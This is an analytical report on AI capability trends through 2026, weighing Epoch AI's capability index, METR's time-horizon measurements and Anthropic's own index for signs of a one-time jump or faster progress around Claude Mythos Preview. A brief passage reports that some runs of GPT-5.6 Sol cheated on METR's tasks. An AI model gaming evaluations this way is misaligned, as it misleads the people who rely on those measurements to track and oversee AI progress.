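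The version with two S-curves is harder to rule out because it allows reasoning to keep adding gains until mid-2026. But an S-curve plotted on a logarithmic scale starts to slow well before its midpoint, and the ECI roughly tracks the logarithm of the time horizon. If this version were right, progress on the ECI should have been slowing by the spring of 2026, but it was at its fastest then. Ge and colleagues say they intend their model to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are, not to serve as a forecast.

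## Do measurements of task length show the same break?

METR's time horizons support the faster rate that Epoch AI found, but they are weaker evidence for a jump. The horizon used to double about every seven months, but since early 2025 its doubling time has been less than four months. Any jump happened while the best models had horizons between a few minutes and half an hour, the range where METR's scale is least informative.

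### From seven months to four

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues fitted a single trend line from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with task length doubling every seven months. They added that growth might have sped up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months, but according to *METR Time Horizons* only six data points supported the faster pace. Without the very shortest tasks, growth from 2023 to 2025 was within 11% of the long-run rate.

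With more evidence available by August, Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time for task length at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Greenblatt also observed that 2025 had brought no very large jumps in progress, although developers had greatly scaled up reinforcement learning.

In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and re-estimated the trend (METR, 2026). Brackets show 95% intervals where METR published them.

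| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days (162–223) | 197 days |
| 2023 to 2025 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| 2024 to 2025 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR didn't re-test any model from before 2023, so the 197 days combines new estimates with three old ones.

The three periods overlap, so the table isn't a before-and-after comparison. A jump within a period also steepens the line fitted to that period, as it does in a hinge fit. The 89-day figure may therefore reflect both a faster rate and a one-time rise in 2024.

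### What the new tasks did to the trend

METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. The measured time horizons of the two GPT-4 models fell by 35% and 57%, while those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. These uneven changes shortened the doubling time, which would have stayed the same if every horizon had changed by the same factor. Over the 986 days from the first GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled 5.7 times on the original tasks, or once every 172 days, and 6.5 times on the revised tasks, or once every 151 days.

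METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. For example, if the added long tasks are a little easier than older ones of the same length, strong models score higher, but weak models don't because they fail all long tasks anyway.

METR had also switched its testing software from its own Vivaria to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. To separate the effect of the software from that of the revised tasks, it ran five models on the original tasks under both systems. GPT-4o and OpenAI's o3 scored significantly higher under Vivaria, but every model's horizon stayed within its earlier interval. On the revised tasks, the three models tested under both systems had almost the same horizons under each: 6 and 5 minutes for GPT-4o, 56 and 57 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 116 and 119 for o3. Most of the shift therefore came from the tasks and from random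 variation between runs.

These checks also show that the size of a jump depends heavily on the tasks. Under Inspect, the horizon of o3, a reasoning model, was 13 times that of GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model, on the original tasks (78 minutes against 6) and 24 times on the revised ones (119 against 5).

Other corrections have moved the level of the trend more than its slope. METR (2026) reported in March that fixing a mistake in its curve-fitting had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling, and earlier models' horizons by less.

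*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tests how uncertainty in human completion times affects the trend. METR treats the average time of the successful human attempts as exact, even when only a few people tried a task or nobody finished it. Allowing for this uncertainty, and for people who failed, changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every variation. But counting the failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3.

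The slope could still be biased. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and the horizons of the strongest models are too low. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

### Tasks too short for the newest models

A horizon is easiest to measure when the tasks include plenty that the model fails. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that in 2025 the best models moved through the one-to-four-hour range, where the original suite had only 14 tasks. One or two extra successes there could raise a model's horizon a lot. A reader commented below the post that Opus 4.5 had about twice GPT-5's horizon, while the average score had risen from 70% to 75%.

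A METR employee replied that the steady doubling doesn't depend on the S-shaped curve that METR fits to each model's results, because other curves also produce it. The doubling occurs because task lengths are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale and models' raw scores rise at a steady pace.

By early 2026 the longest tasks were running out too. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, more than a year of progress even at the faster rate. In January, Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast that the best model at the end of the year would reach 24 hours.

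Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Cheating makes the results even harder to interpret. METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at about 11 hours when it counted cheating runs as failures, 71 hours when it left them out, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR didn't consider any of these estimates robust.

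METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), presented new evaluations of public models on 20 November 2026. The evaluations added more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

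The times people need for the new tasks are mostly estimates. This was already a weakness of Time Horizon 1.1, where METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The result also covers only work that a computer can check. When METR asked models to design evaluations for its own research, its staff judged none of the evaluations good enough to use.

### A faster rate, a jump, or both?

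The easier question is whether the doubling time shortened, because answering it requires only models from after the transition. This comparison uses five leading models released between February 2025 and February 2026 and omits others that METR measured in those months, such as GPT-5.2. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the five models' time horizons gives a doubling time of 109 days, or 120 days without the uncertain figure for Opus 4.6.

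If reasoning models had brought only a jump, those five horizons would lie on a higher line with the old slope. The table compares the faster line with this jump-only line, which doubles every 196 days and is set at the best-fitting height. Both lines are separate calculations based on METR's published horizons.

| Model | Measured horizon in minutes (95% interval) | Jump only | Faster rate |
|---|---|---|---|
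| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 60 (32–106) | 113 | 71 |
| o3, April 2025 | 121 (74–201) | 136 | 98 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 214 (117–480) | 202 | 201 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 320 (170–729) | 298 | 402 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | about 720 (318–3,960) | 386 | 639 |

The jump-only line is about twice the measured value at the start and about half of it at the end. The two slopes differ by nearly four standard errors, though this somewhat overstates the certainty because the models took the same tasks and their errors are correlated. But the jump-only line would have reached only about 18 hours by the date of the November update, while GPT-6 Astra's task length is a working week, or about 40 hours. The update's figure of 3.6 months is also almost exactly 109 days, so the faster rate seems to have lasted through most of 2026.

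It is harder to tell whether the level jumped. The faster trend line, extended back to o1-preview's release on 12 September 2024, gives a task length of about 25 minutes. The size of any jump depends on where the old line was that day, and that varies with the earlier model it starts from. Here the old line starts from each of three models in turn and doubles every 196 days, the old pace.

| Old line starts from | Measured horizon | Old line on 12 September 2024 | Implied jump |
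|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 24 minutes | none |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 3.6 minutes | 11 minutes | 2.3-fold |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 6 minutes | 9 minutes | 2.7-fold |

If the old line starts from the first GPT-4, a change in slope alone explains everything after September 2024, but the line is too high for the two later models. It puts GPT-4o at 16 minutes, while the top of METR's interval for that model is 12 minutes. An old line through GPT-4o needs a jump as well as a new slope, and it makes the first GPT-4 an outlier, 2.6 times better than the trend. The first GPT-4 is also an outlier in the ECI. Epoch AI found both a jump and a change in slope when it used a fit that allows both.

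The order in which models set records is evidence against a clean jump at o1. In METR's original series, o1-preview held the record for only 40 days before the new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not a reasoning model, took it. On the ECI, that Claude model was 4.6 points below the reasoning line, a gap that corresponds to about half the time horizon. If the ECI's jump had carried over to METR's tasks, the Claude model shouldn't have beaten o1-preview.

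### Where the scale is flat

A jump in the time horizon might also come from the way METR converts difficulty into time. METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-analysed METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models without this assumption. They estimated each task's difficulty from which models solved it, then fitted a flexible curve of difficulty against human time.

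The curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person 25 minutes is only slightly harder for AI than one that takes 3, so a model that improves slightly can cross this stretch quickly. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Every figure in the last table lies in this flat stretch, from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes to the 25 minutes on the faster line, so the possible jump from 9 to 25 minutes may reflect only a small gain in ability. The flat stretch also makes the early horizons imprecise, which may be why the GPT-4 models' horizons changed so much when METR revised its tasks.

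The flat stretch can't explain the faster rate since 2025, because the horizons from that period start at an hour. That is above the flat stretch, in the range where Nguyen and Fithian find that difficulty again rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They also don't dispute METR's exponential trend, since release dates aren't used to estimate the horizons.

### When did the trend bend?

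A hinge fit to all of METR's record-setting models from GPT-2 onward has a better BIC than a single straight line and bends in February or March 2024. Across thousands of refits, each leaving out a random fifth of the models, the middle half of the bend dates runs from late February to early May 2024, and 95% fall before about mid-May, months before o1-preview.

That has set off a search for a cause, and none of the usual candidates fits the date:

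- Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models to give answers that people prefer, is too early. OpenAI used it for InstructGPT in 2022.
- Chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, is too late, since o1-preview was the first model with it built in. Several models without it are already on the faster trend.
- A secret technique is possible, but one important enough to change the trend for good would probably have become known by now.

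Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers is a better candidate, because developers may have used it before they released reasoning models. Some people suspected this because Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, was unusually good at software engineering. But outsiders don't know when companies began using the method on a large scale. Cleaner training data might also have helped, but it has no clear starting date either.

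The date of the change may be wrong. A hinge fit puts it too early if there was a jump, and the data constrain it only loosely. The faster line crosses the three old lines in the last table at very different times: early September 2024 for the line from GPT-4, late November 2023 for the line from the November 2023 version, and late September 2023 for the line from GPT-4o. With a year's uncertainty, o1 did not come out too late to be the cause. Separate lines for models with and without chain of thought also fit the horizons well, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet's return to the top suggests that chain of thought was not the only change.

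### Two technologies, each with a limit

The temporary speed-up that Ge and colleagues describe would explain the break without any lasting change in the rate. In symbols, their model of two multiplied S-curves is

horizon = c₁ × base × (1 + c₂ × reasoning)

where c₁ and c₂ are constants, and the reasoning term counts only for models trained to reason. On their account, base ability drove the early growth and then levelled off as larger training runs became too expensive. Reasoning took over in late 2024. Because the two multiply, their successive waves can look like one exponential.

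Ge and colleagues compared this with a version in which both abilities grow exponentially. The root-mean-square error against the measured horizons was about 14 minutes for the S-curves, about 54 for the exponentials and 18 for METR's simple trend. They caution that the comparison isn't rigorous, because their model has more coefficients than METR's trend and the fits minimise different errors.

Other work confirms that horizons up to early 2026 can't rule out a limit. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted four curves to the revised data: steady doubling, two that can accelerate, and one that levels off. All four fitted about equally well. The horizon reaches one month around September 2028 under steady doubling and around November 2027 under a quadratic curve, but almost never under the curve that levels off. METR rejects curves that level off because the early part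 of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data can produce very different ceilings.

Horizons published since then contradict Ge and colleagues' single S-curve, which had a ceiling of about 200 minutes. Opus 4.6's horizon is about 720 minutes, and even the bottom of its interval is 318 minutes.

The two-part model's reasoning curve reaches its midpoint in June 2026. By its midpoint, an S-curve's percentage growth rate has fallen to half of what it was at the start, so the doubling time should lengthen once reasoning supplies most of the growth. It was 109 days for the five models released up to February 2026, and METR's figure in November was still about 110. That counts against the fitted dates, although errors in the estimated human times for the new, longer tasks could hide a slowdown.

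The model also limits how far the horizon can grow. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint, and in the model both curves are past theirs. Each factor can therefore at most double, so the horizon can grow to at most four times its June 2026 level. If it kept doubling every 110 days, it would pass that limit in mid-January 2027. Ge and colleagues could then refit the model with a later midpoint, but the case for a near-term plateau would be weaker.

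## Was Claude Mythos Preview a one-time jump?

On Anthropic's own index, Claude Mythos Preview looks like a one-time jump, but the data don't yet rule out a lasting speed-up. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected companies because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It scored well above the trend line through earlier Claude models. The strongest models since then have stayed about as far above that line, as expected after a one-time jump. But they came out so soon afterwards, and their scores are so uncertain, that a doubled rate of improvement would have produced similar results.

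### The speed-up Anthropic is watching for

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that automates research. The system card for Mythos Preview (the safety document released with the model) gives two ways to cross it. Either AI becomes able to replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or AI doing research dramatically speeds up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Anthropic wants the threshold to trigger early in a feedback loop, before progress speeds up enormously.

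Only acceleration caused by AI counts toward the threshold. Hiring more people or buying more computing power would also speed up progress, so either could trigger a threshold based on the total pace. Anthropic uses the total pace only as a filter. If progress hasn't sped up, the company reasons, then AI can't have sped it up. If progress has sped up, it looks for the cause.

That reasoning has a gap, because AI could be offsetting a slowdown. In its later card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic calls internal use of AI a key factor in maintaining the current rate of progress. If new ideas keep getting harder to find, AI could do a growing share of the research while the trend stays straight.

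### How Anthropic measures the pace

The Anthropic ECI (AECI) uses the same method as Epoch AI's index, including its S-shaped curves, but adds Anthropic's own test results. The April version covered about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal ones. Only a few models and tests link the two sets of data, so AECI scores aren't comparable with public ECI scores.

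To measure the pace, Anthropic keeps only the Claude models that set a company record, each at its best-scoring settings. It then fits separate lines before and after a breakpoint and calculates the ratio of their slopes. For Mythos Preview, it did this with the breakpoint at each of the three preceding models, and the ratios ranged from 1.86 to 4.3.

Most of the benchmarks are too easy for Mythos Preview, which makes its capability hard to estimate precisely. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, a model that scores 50% gains about 5 percentage points for each extra point of capability, while a model that scores 97% gains only 0.6. An error of one percentage point in the benchmark score therefore shifts the capability estimate by 0.2 points at 50% and by 1.6 points at 97%.

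Anthropic estimates the uncertainty by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. In the June version, the 95% interval for Mythos Preview ran from 156.19 to 162.84, which implies a standard error of about 1.7 points. Anthropic also removed groups of benchmarks and models. It then recreated the index as of each earlier release date to check whether every new model looks like a break when it is the newest. The trend bent upwards at Mythos Preview, but Anthropic found that the size of the bend varied a lot with the data and method.

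### A jump is enough to produce those ratios

Mythos Preview is 5.8 points above a line fitted to Anthropic's eight records up to Claude Opus 4.6, and that line rises by 13.6 points a year. The figures are from Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7, released nine days after the Mythos Preview announcement, as quoted in a reader's comment on *Over eight months of progress in two*, a LessWrong essay about Mythos Preview.

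Suppose that this was a pure jump and the underlying rate never changed. Between the breakpoint and Mythos Preview, the record gains whatever the old line gains plus the jump. Dividing that by the old line's gain gives

slope ratio = 1 + J / (g × W)

where J is the jump, g the old rate and W the time from the breakpoint to Mythos Preview. The formula assumes that the model at the breakpoint lies on the old line. Here J/g is 5.8/13.6 = 0.43 years, or 156 days, so the ratio is 1 plus 156 divided by the number of days. The table applies this to the release dates of the two preceding models and to a breakpoint six months back.

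| Breakpoint | Days before Mythos Preview | Gain on the old line | Gain with the jump | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Opus 4.6 | 61 | 2.3 | 8.1 | 3.6 |
| Anthropic's Opus 4.5 | 134 | 5.0 | 10.8 | 2.2 |
| Six months earlier | 181 | 6.7 | 12.5 | 1.86 |

A jump alone can account for nearly the whole published range of ratios. The top value, 4.3, would follow if Opus 4.6 had scored 1.7 points below the line, which is well within its likely error. The same jump gives a ratio of 1.4 with one year of data and 1.2 with two years.

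The ratio is also very sensitive to noise over such short periods. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, an error of 1.7 points in Mythos Preview's score alone would change the ratio by 0.75. The evidence that Mythos Preview is above the line is stronger, because the 5.8-point gap is more than three standard errors.

Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of the old trend. It brought roughly seven months of ordinary progress in the two months after Opus 4.6, a little less than the essay's title suggests. The 5.8-point jump still falls well short of Anthropic's threshold of two years of progress in one year. That would take about 27 points, and the jump plus a year at the old rate gives 19.

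### Why Anthropic did not blame AI-driven research

Anthropic gave four reasons for concluding that AI had not doubled its pace. The most direct is that it interviewed the people behind the gains it could identify and found they had made them without significant help from the AI models of the time. The company concedes that it can't substantiate this publicly because the details are commercially sensitive, but it gave outside reviewers more information.

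It also argues that the bend reflects whatever went into building Mythos Preview, so if AI assistance had caused it, earlier models would have provided that assistance. This defence is weaker than it sounds, because a company that had crossed the threshold one model earlier would still have crossed it. The argument does suggest a test. If Mythos Preview speeds up research, later models should rise further above the old trend line.

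The third reason is that research speeds up by less than researchers do, because testing promising ideas still takes computing power. Anthropic staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, and Anthropic calculated that this would less than double the overall pace. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions what the fourfold figure means.

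Finally, when Anthropic looked into early reports that Mythos Preview had independently made major research contributions, the contributions turned out to be smaller than claimed. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic admits to some selection bias, since it followed up only the positive claims.

These reasons are about what caused the rise. Even if people made all the advances, that doesn't show whether the pace will fall back, because human advances presumably produced the old trend too. A run of unusually good ideas could raise the rate for years without any help from AI. The index also did not decide the outcome. According to Anthropic, the most important factor was that the model did not seem close to replacing its researchers in daily work. That was one company official's qualitative judgement, and Anthropic was less confident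 in it than for any earlier model.

### Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on 16 April and acknowledged that it was weaker than Mythos Preview (Axios, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos*, 2026). Opus 4.7 scored 1.0 point above the old trend line, within its usual scatter. The LessWrong commenter took this as a sign that Mythos Preview hadn't sped up Anthropic's research enough to affect the Opus models.

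That is weak evidence, because Mythos Preview had so little time to affect Opus 4.7. Anthropic's staff first got wide access to Mythos Preview on 24 February, 51 days before Opus 4.7 came out. Developers can also train a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. If Anthropic trained Opus 4.7 on Mythos Preview's outputs, that may be the only reason Opus 4.7 stayed on the line.

Claude Opus 4.8 was on trend as well. Anthropic scored it at 155.5, between Opus 4.7 at 154.1 and Mythos Preview at 158.3. Anthropic based the score on only 11 evaluations, down from 25 for earlier launches.

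Neither model changed the slope ratio, because the calculation uses only models that set a record. After a single unusually high score, any number of weaker models can therefore follow without lowering the ratio. The range stayed at 1.86 to 4.3 until another model set a record.

### Mythos 5

That model was Claude Mythos 5, which came out in June together with Claude Fable 5, the version for general use. Anthropic scored it at 161.29, compared with 158.91 for the best version of Mythos Preview. The gain of 2.38 points in 63 days works out to 13.8 points a year, almost exactly the old rate. Anthropic concluded that the old trend line had continued, "simply shifted up by the Mythos Preview capability jump", and that the result was inconsistent with compounding.

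The agreement is less impressive than it looks. The table shows what Mythos 5 should have scored under four assumptions about what happened in April.

| After Mythos Preview | Points a year | Expected score for Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Back to the old line (an outlier) | 13.6 | 155.5 |
| Old rate on a higher line (a jump) | 13.6 | 161.3 |
| Doubled rate | 27.2 | 163.6 |
| Pace since Opus 4.6 continues | 48.3 | 167.2 |

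The 95% interval for Mythos 5 runs from 157.3 to 165.4. It excludes the predictions for an outlier and for a continuation of the spring's pace, but the predictions for a one-time jump and for a doubled rate are both well inside it. Mythos 5 is therefore good evidence that the gain was real and that progress didn't continue at the spring's pace. It provides very little evidence for or against a doubling, which is the change that Anthropic's threshold is about.

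The uncertainty in Mythos Preview's score widens the range further. If the errors in the two models' scores are independent, the 2.38-point gain has a standard error of about 2.7. The 95% range for the yearly rate then runs from a fall of 16 points to a rise of 44, and the upper end is more than three times the old pace. The errors are probably correlated, since both models took many of the same tests, but the correlation would have to exceed about 0.8 for the comparison to rule out a doubled rate.

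With scores this uncertain, two models would have to be about 140 days apart before a doubled rate of progress produced a gap of two standard errors. Mythos 5 came less than half that time after Mythos Preview. The comparison is also slightly biased towards showing a small gain, because Anthropic chose the highest score among several versions of Mythos Preview, and that score is probably a little too high.

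When Anthropic refitted the index for Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5's score fell from 161.29 to 159.46. That drop of 1.8 points is three-quarters of the gain Anthropic had used to judge the pace, though the company notes that such shifts are well within its error bars. Mythos Preview's score will have moved in the refit too, so the gain may have changed by less than 1.8 points.

### Above the trend and on it

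Anthropic's card describes Mythos 5 in two ways that seem to conflict. The section on the index places the model about as far above the historical trend line as Mythos Preview, but the conclusion describes it as advancing the frontier "while remaining on the established capability-over-time trend".

Both descriptions can be true because they refer to different lines. Mythos 5 is above the line fitted before Mythos Preview, and on a parallel line 5.8 points higher. The card also mentions "a similarly-sized jump as observed with Mythos Preview", which could suggest a second jump. With a second jump, Mythos 5 would have scored about 167.

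The ambiguity matters because Anthropic argues that a model on the existing trend is evidence against a recent change in slope. That argument would be strong if Mythos 5 were on the old line, which eight earlier models had established. But the higher line passes through only one earlier model, Mythos Preview, and Anthropic assumed the line's slope. Any later model scoring near 161 would have seemed to confirm that line.

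METR tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos Preview on 38 of its hardest software tasks and found the results consistent with a roughly on-trend advance. But the tasks were too easy to set an upper limit on the model's abilities, so the test couldn't have detected a large departure from the trend.

### Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1

Claude Opus 5, released in July, complicates the answer. Anthropic scored it at 162.1, with an interval from 158.0 to 167.3. This was the highest score up to then, but too close to Mythos 5's for the difference to be meaningful. Opus 5 was the first Opus model above the old trend. Anthropic didn't see this as a further change of slope, but called the picture "not conclusive".

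Anthropic's best score rose by only 0.8 points from Mythos 5 to Opus 5, but progress within the Opus series was much faster. In April, Opus 4.7 was only 1 point above the old trend. By mid-July the old trend would have reached about 156.8, and Opus 5 was about 5 points above that. By this rough calculation, Opus models improved about 2.3 times as fast as the old trend over those three months.

This would make sense if Opus models made the same jump as Mythos Preview about three months later, once Anthropic had built those advances into them. The speed-up in the Opus series would then be temporary. The other explanation is that progress sped up across the company, and Opus 5's score alone can't rule that out. Anthropic argues that its internal measures of how much AI speeds up research showed no break when Opus 5 arrived. It also would have expected its staff to adopt Opus 5 more than they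 did if the model were a large practical step beyond Mythos 5.

By the time of the card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic was more confident. The card gives these scores, all from the same version of the index:

| Model | AECI score | 95% interval | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 159.46 | 156.30–165.46 | 97 |
| Opus 5 | 160.73 | 157.35–167.11 | 64 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 161.98 | 158.20–169.00 | 46 |

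Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview's jump was probably "a one-time event that shifted the entire trend line upward". The longer run of data supports this somewhat better. The record rose by 2.4 points from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 and by another 2.5 from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1, for a total of 4.9. The card for Mythos 5.1 cites a risk report from August, so the two gains together took at least 116 days. Over 116 days, the record would rise by 4.3 points at the old rate and by 8.6 at double that rate. The measured gain is close to what the old rate predicts, but its standard error is roughly 3 points, so it is only a little more than one standard error below what the doubled rate predicts. If Mythos 5.1 came out after the start of August, the gap from the doubled rate is larger.

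Other tests of Mythos 5.1 had mixed results. In CoBench, an internal evaluation, a model gets a snapshot of Anthropic's systems from a past date and must find the causes of problems that engineers later solved. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Opus 5 and above Mythos 5, which had scored below Mythos Preview in an earlier run. But METR found that Mythos 5.1 did far better than public models at speeding up the training of a small language model, and called this consistent with an above-trend gain in some skills that matter for AI research. It added that Anthropic may have trained its models on similar tasks.

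Anthropic also acknowledges that its measures lag, so it would have trouble seeing a very recent acceleration. The lag matters most for detecting a feedback loop, because Mythos Preview's effect would show up only in models that researchers had built with its help.

### A bigger model, a research advance or the choice of tests

Mythos Preview belongs to a new class of models larger than Opus. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on the Opus 4.7 card by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, argues that size may explain much of the jump. Opus 4.7 was almost exactly on the trend line, so the distance of Mythos Preview above the line roughly indicates how much the larger size contributed. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay on Mythos Preview, also considers a larger model class or an unusually large amount of computing power as the cause, and notes that the jump might then be temporary.

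Moving to a larger model class should bring only a one-time jump unless the company keeps moving to larger classes, because the next model of the same size has no size advantage over its predecessor. That fits the small gain from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5. It doesn't explain Opus 5, which matched Mythos 5 despite being in the smaller class. Either Anthropic found a way to get similar results without the extra size, or something besides size also improved Mythos Preview.

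A research advance explains Opus 5 more easily, because a better training method can be used for models of any size. Anthropic attributes the gains it could identify to specific human advances but hasn't described them, so outsiders can't tell whether they amount to one discovery or whether discoveries are coming faster. One discovery would raise capabilities once and reach the smaller models after a delay, while a faster pace of discovery would keep raising the frontier. The small gains from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.1 are weak evidence against a faster pace.

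The size of the jump depends on the choice of tests, which Anthropic considers its greatest source of uncertainty. Two of its own tests illustrate this. In one, a model has to write a working attack on an old version of Firefox, starting from known crashes. Mythos Preview succeeded in 70.8% of attempts, compared with 1.2% for Opus 4.7 and 8.8% for Opus 4.8. In the other, a model has to speed up the training of a small language model. When Anthropic re-ran this test on identical hardware, the average speed-up was 16 times for Opus 4.5, 31 for Opus 4.6, 61 for Mythos Preview and 70 for Mythos 5. Each of the first two steps is roughly a doubling, so on a logarithmic scale Mythos Preview continued an already fast trend, and progress slowed afterwards.

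An index with many tests like the Firefox one would therefore show a bigger jump than an index with many tests like the training one. Anthropic uses the benchmarks it regularly tracks, and concedes that this is a kind of selection. Its error bars show how much a score changes when some of these benchmarks are left out, but not how much it would change with a different collection.

A benchmark collection that favours Mythos models would raise the scores of Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 by about the same amount, so it would exaggerate the jump in April but barely change the gain between the two models. Doubts about the benchmarks therefore weaken the evidence for the size of the jump more than the evidence for the pace after it. The main problem with the evidence for the pace is its wide uncertainty intervals.

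## Do the record scores of autumn 2026 mark another change?

The autumn scores are about as high as the existing trend could produce by chance, and there are too few of them to show whether the trend has changed again. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, scored 174 on the ECI. That is 6 points above Epoch AI's trend line for that date and at the top of its predicted range. A revision of the index may explain part of the gap. Models released by May 2027 should show whether the score was an outlier, a one-time jump or the start of faster progress.

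### A forecast made before the scores

Epoch AI fitted its line for reasoning models to the scores available on 1 September 2026 and extended it to January 2027. The line is a fair test because it couldn't be adjusted to suit models that weren't out yet. The table compares the scores of recent record-setting models with the line.

| Model | Release date (2026) | Score | Line that day | 90% range |
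|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 162.5 | 162.0 | 158.9–166.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | about 1 September | 164 | 165.2 | 161.9–170.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | early September | 166, later 169 | about 165.5 | 162–171 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 174 | 167.9 | 164.4–173.9 |

The scores for Fable 5.1 and the first score for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra come from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Both models were close to the line. Epoch AI later put Astra at 169, still inside the range, and Fable 5.2 at 174. It called the new record notable and higher than the pre-Astra trend would have predicted, but also "just one data point".

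On 17 November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2 on the index.

No model set a record between 9 June and 1 September, and by then the trend line was 2.7 points above the best score. Some of the autumn's rise therefore only brought scores back to the trend line.

### What the 90% range covers

The 90% range applies to the score of a single new record-setting model released on a given day. It is wider than the uncertainty about the line because models scatter around the line. Epoch AI recalculated the index 500 times on resampled data, fitted a new line each time and allowed for the scatter around each one. The range leaves out the lowest and highest 5% of the resulting predictions.

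A separate ordinary regression that treats the scores of the same 13 records as exact gives a range of only 165.4 to 170.4 for 9 November, and Fable 5.2 would be far outside it. Epoch AI's range is almost twice as wide because a different selection of benchmark results can tilt the whole line. Epoch AI's range is the better guide because the scores aren't exact.

If the old trend continues, about one record in 20 should land above the top of the range by chance. Between September 2024 and June 2026 a new record came every 53 days on average, so checking each one would produce a false alarm about once every three years. Fable 5.2 is a borderline case of this kind.

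A score above the range is evidence against the old line, but a single reading can't separate a jump from a faster rate.

### A revised index

The line and the new score come from different versions of the index. Epoch AI refits the index whenever it adds results, and in November it also replaced the statistical method. The new method is Bayesian and calculates how probable each possible value is instead of finding a single best fit. Epoch AI now publishes the average of each model's distribution as the model's score, with a 90% interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

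*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) says that the new method justifies its uncertainty estimates better and allows direct comparisons between models. For example, Epoch AI gives Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Fable 5.1. Barry adds that switching to it moved scores by only about 1 point on average for models stronger than GPT-4, but doesn't give the direction.

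Astra's score rose by about 3 points between its two published values. Epoch AI may have added new test results for Astra between them, so the change in method may not account for the whole rise. Epoch AI hasn't published a version of the September line on the new scale. The next table shows how much the answer would change if the revisions had raised the line by various amounts.

| Assumed rise in the line | Line on 9 November | Top of the 90% range | Fable 5.2 above the line |
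|---|---|---|---|
| None | 167.9 | 173.9 | 6.1 |
| 1 point (the average change) | 168.9 | 174.9 | 5.1 |
| 3 points (as for Astra) | 170.9 | 176.9 | 3.1 |

With a 1-point rise, Fable 5.2 would already be inside the range. A 3-point rise is unlikely, because Epoch AI found that the new method had not notably changed any leading model's score.

The new method also has to handle tests on which the best models score close to 100%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, 99.9% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test. On the ECI's S-shaped curve, no finite capability gives an expected score of exactly 100%, so Epoch AI lowers perfect scores to 99.9% before fitting. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) drew attention to this step a week after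 the change.

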